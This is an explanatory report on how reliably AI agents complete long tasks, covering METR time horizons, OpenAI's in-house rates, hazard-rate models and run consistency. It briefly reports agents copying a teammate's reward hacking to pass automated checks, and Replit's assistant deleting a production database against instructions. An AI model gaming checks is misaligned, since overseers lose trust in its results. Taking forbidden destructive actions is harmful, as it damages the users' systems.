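Results varied by type of task far more than the averages suggest. On financial analysis, where agents can study different documents in parallel, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Error propagation does the most damage in long chains of dependent steps like this one.

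Agents can pick up cheating from one another as well as wrong results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although cheating to pass an automated check is not the same as making a mistake.

Better models seem to gain less from working in teams. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, because the losses from coordination then outweighed the remaining room for improvement. More capable models did better in every arrangement, but with a fixed token budget, adding agents did not dependably make a good agent more reliable.

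## How long and how reliably AI agents work

Sums and puzzles let researchers separate one kind of error propagation from another, but people don't use agents for such tasks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures agents on software work and reports the result as a length of time, called a time horizon. The horizon has been growing about tenfold a year. This growth does not by itself show that long tasks are ceasing to be a problem, as many people take it to, because the horizon is only one point on a curve of success rate against task length. An agent with a horizon of a full working week may still fail one half-hour job in twenty.

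### What METR measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. The agent is usually several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it works alone for two hours.

METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then makes six separate attempts, and a program usually decides whether each one succeeded. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

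ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the success rate on tasks of length t. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(α/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Unlike the step-count horizon, this one doesn't use a step error rate. Human time is a proxy for both the number of steps and their difficulty, which are hard to separate because long tasks tend to be difficult. METR also excludes work that is merely long. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated, since a thousand people could divide them up. By that rule, even a very long running sum would hardly count as a long task.

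### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 the best agents had become too capable for the suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for the working week, but METR's headline figure is normally the 50% horizon. If the working week is also a 50% horizon, and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours.

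The growth rate depends on which models and tasks are included. The first three rows below come from METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| January 2026 suite | since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 suite | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 suite | recent models | about 110 days |

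The November figure implies much faster progress than the original trend, but slower progress than the January estimate for models released since 2024. Because the tasks changed, the difference from January doesn't show that progress slowed.

Changing the tasks also changes the horizons themselves. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 with the January suite, although the model was the same. The human times are another weak point, because in January METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates too.

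In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the human times are all too long or too short by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons are off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The growth rate is therefore more certain than any particular horizon, but it could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times on those tasks too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

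Multiplying the horizon by a given factor also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If errors simply accumulated with length, a 30-minute task would give an agent 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one. In that range, at least, something other than length determines which tasks agents fail.

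The update also included a few tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and staff scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend, so the working-week figure applies to work with a checkable answer.

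### Why the trend says little about size

METR plots horizons against release date. On the January suite, the original GPT-4 (2023) has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 (2025) has a horizon of 214 minutes. Developers changed much more than the number of parameters in those two years. They trained models with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, let them reason for longer, and taught them to use tools. Most leading developers keep their parameter counts secret, so outsiders can't plot the horizon against size.

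The software around the model affects the result too. When METR moved to a new system for running its tests, it ran five models on the same tasks under the old and new systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Chance could explain much of these changes, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old system.

The pattern of progress also points to training. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers had deliberately worked on these areas, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. A general effect of size should have shown up more evenly across tasks, although Epoch AI had little data on other kinds.

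The scaling exponents from earlier sections allow a rough estimate of how much models would have to grow to produce this trend through size alone. A doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. If step errors fell only as fast as the parameter term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that increase would take about 900 times as many parameters every year, which no developer is known to have managed. With the much steeper exponent from Serval's test of flagging repeated codes, it would take about 2.6 times as many. METR's trend doesn't show which exponent applies to software work, or how much of the growth, if any, came from size.

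### Success rates inside OpenAI

Test results overstate how well agents do on real work, because a task has to be specified clearly before a program can mark it. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. It also points out that the people it timed were new to the project. An experienced employee would often be faster, so a task that METR rates at one hour may take a company's own staff less time.

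*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) gives figures for the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) lists the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

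The rates at least doubled in seven months. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The rise may also understate progress if researchers gave better agents harder tasks of the same length.

The averages cover very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of the time at complex programming for inference, the running of trained models. Earlier, in September, OpenAI had said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it now had an automated "research intern" that could do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such an agent may still fail most half-day tasks.

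We can use METR's formula to estimate rough horizons from these rates if we treat each band as a single length, its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The October figure is still far below a working week, but the growth is not much slower than METR's. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Each month has only two data points, so the 80% figures in particular are long extrapolations.

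### Naam's criticism and the replies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used the same kind of data to criticize forecasts based on METR's chart. He compared in-house horizons at OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's method would give for the same models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. For September's best models, the METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours, which Naam put at 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Faisal quotes an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

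Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The rough calculation above supports this at 80% success, but much less so at 50%. Judged by the 80% horizon alone, agents would seem to have barely improved, although they now finish twice as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

Naam's post addresses three objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, may be the wrong starting point. Naam relied on a conversion from the index to METR horizons, which METR had not measured directly, and the 26.7-hour figure is well above the 16 hours at which METR's measurements became unreliable. This is a good reason to distrust the exact ratios, but the conversion error would have to be enormous to explain a 33-fold gap.

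Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. Naam said little about Anthropic's models because, he says, the company has not released comparable figures. But such a lead would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's in-house results with estimates for its own models.

Agents may fail some delegated tasks because the tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't support, or forget to give the agent access to a file. If a quarter of tasks at every length were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time, so its 80% horizon would be zero. The table repeats the calculation for October after removing an assumed share of impossible tasks.

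| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

If a large share of the tasks were impossible, correcting for them would lengthen the 80% horizon almost fivefold, but most of Naam's gap would remain. The correction would also make little difference to a manager, who has to deal with the failed job whatever caused it.

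Epoch AI's own experience supports Naam's broader point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A pass-or-fail result doesn't give a time horizon, though, so it can't show how large the gap is.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

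The dispute depends partly on how success rates fall as tasks get longer, since two agents with the same 50% horizon can have vastly different 80% or 99% horizons. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest possible pattern, a constant hazard rate, in which the risk of failing stays the same throughout a task and success therefore has a half-life. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon then completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a half-hour task 71% of the time. This is LeCun's formula with task length measured in human time instead of tokens.

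Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change of mind to Gus Hamilton, who in January had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. In terms of the 50% horizon T, it gives

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. With k = 0.6, for example, each doubling of elapsed time lowers it by about 24%. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a part that wears out.

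Every model in Hamilton's analysis had a k below 1. Most of the improvement between model generations came from a lower hazard rate throughout the task, while k barely changed. Ord puts the typical k at about 0.6. Hamilton gives 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, compared with 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks.

Hamilton also reported no correlation between k and model size, but the comparison used each model's accuracy, and developers have not published the sizes of many of these models. The result is better read as a finding that k did not tend to be lower in more capable models.

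A small difference in k matters a lot at high success rates. The table shows this for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Value of k | 99% horizon | 90% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 400-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 35 minutes | 6.1 hours | 12.9 hours | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 22 minutes | 4.9 hours | 11.4 hours | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2 minutes | 1.7 hours | 6.0 hours | 6% |
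| 0.37 (people) | 1.5 seconds | 15 minutes | 1.9 hours | 20% |

Ord's change to a lower k implies that the agent is more likely to complete very long tasks than he had thought, but less likely to complete short ones. With k = 0.6, the agent can handle tasks of only up to 2 minutes if it must succeed 99% of the time.

Such a short horizon is not a reliable prediction. The last row implies that people who succeed at half of week-long tasks would fail 1% of tasks lasting 1.5 seconds, which reflects extrapolating the curve too far more than how people perform. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and according to Ord it makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible beforehand, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

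OpenAI's in-house figures show a pattern similar to METR's. With a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. Weibull curves fitted to the October and March figures have a k of about 0.44 and 0.47 respectively, so k hardly changed while the success rate doubled.

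The Weibull curve also implies a larger gain in reliability. It puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 3 minutes in March and 10 minutes in October, roughly a tripling, whereas METR's curve shows growth of less than a third. The disagreement over whether agents have become more dependable on short jobs therefore comes partly from the choice of formula, and only success rates on those jobs can settle it.

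METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Researchers would need about 300 independent tasks of suitable length, with no failures at all, to be 95% sure that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. The tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones would spoil the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends.

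That expectation is consistent with a stable k. If k stays the same, every horizon grows by the same factor, so the 99% horizon would also double every 3.6 months. It would reach an eight-hour working day in about 14 months if it starts at 35 minutes, or about 28 months if it starts at 2 minutes. The uncertainty over the shape of the curve therefore amounts to a little over a year of progress, provided that the trend continues and k holds steady at such high success rates, where nobody has measured it.

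### The rival explanation

Hamilton inferred the falling hazard rate by comparing success on short tasks with success on *different*, longer ones. METR's data do not record when an agent goes wrong. The rate could fall because agents become less likely to fail as they work on a task, perhaps because they recover from early mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Zhao's proof implies.

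Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate within each task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. The last column shows the half-life implied by the average success rate at each task length.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Apparent half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 2.2 hours |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 3.5 hours |
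| 16 hours | practically zero | 50% | 25% | 8 hours |
| 64 hours | practically zero | 6% | 3% | 12.8 hours |

The successes on long tasks all come from the easy half, which makes the agent appear to become almost six times more durable as tasks get longer.

METR has evidence that tasks differ in this way. It tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's horizon, which was then 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would be expected to succeed six times in a row on fewer than 2% of tasks, and to fail six times in a row on fewer than 2%.

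If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, differences between tasks account for about two thirds of the variation in its results. Repeated runs add little new information when an AI almost always succeeds or almost always fails at a task. Nguyen and Fithian account for this by adding a parameter to their model for the correlation between an AI's runs on the same task. They need it even after estimating how hard each task is for AI systems in general, because a task can be easier for one system than for another.

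The low human k could also come from differences in skill among METR's human testers. Someone who knew the right technique could finish a task on which another expert got stuck. Those differences would flatten the human curve even if each person's risk of failure stayed constant, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is weak evidence that people are better than agents at catching their mistakes.

Even if the rival explanation is right, the hazard rate could still really fall on some tasks. For instance, an agent that has got a program running may be past the hardest part. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks many times and record when each run first went wrong. In Zhao's experiment, which used the same arithmetic steps in shorter and longer tasks, the risk rose with length, but arithmetic without tools differs a good deal from software work.

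The two explanations lead to different expectations about scale. If agents fail because small slips accumulate, a lower error rate per step lengthens the tasks they can do. If they fail because a third of tasks require a skill or a piece of information they lack, making fewer slips won't help with those tasks. A larger model may acquire the skill, perhaps quite suddenly, but the smooth decline of the training loss can't be used to predict when.

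### Consistency across runs

An average success rate hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The table compares four patterns of results. The second resembles GPT-5's results near its horizon. The last column assumes a perfect checker can recognize a success.

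| Agent's results | Average success | Consistency | Two runs both succeed | At least one success in six runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Always solves a third, never another third, 50% on the rest | 50% | 0.67 | 42% | 66% |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 0 | 25% | 98% |
| 90% on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 81% | practically 100% |

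The inconsistent agent in the third row is the most useful of the first three when there is a good checker, because another attempt usually works. Without a good checker, the agent in the first row is easier to work with, because its users can learn which jobs to do themselves. GPT-5's pattern limits how much the checkers and repeated attempts described in the previous section can help. On tasks near its horizon, six attempts with a perfect checker would raise the success rate from 50% to only about 66%.

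Rabanser and colleagues combined outcome consistency with other measures into an overall reliability score. The other measures cover whether the agent takes similar actions and has similar costs each time, whether it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the reliability score improved only slightly. The leading developers' models had similar reliability scores.

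This counts against assuming that more capable agents will automatically be more dependable. It is weaker evidence that mistakes are as common as before, because an agent can lose points without making a mistake, for example by reaching the same answer through two different correct routes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such variety can be harmless in open-ended creative work.

Outcome consistency can fall when an agent improves. A task the agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent. If a better version solves it half the time, accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 50% while consistency falls from 1 to 0. Consistency starts to rise again only when the success rate passes 50%. Models learning many new tasks may therefore show flat consistency for a while, even though they fail less often. The effect disappears at high success rates. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every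 task has a consistency of 0.96, so any agent reliable enough for high-stakes work will also be consistent.

Some failures also do far more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. They keep their measure of safety out of the overall score because an average would make an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% look almost perfect. METR's time horizon doesn't account for severity either, since a deleted database and a harmless wrong answer each count as one failure.
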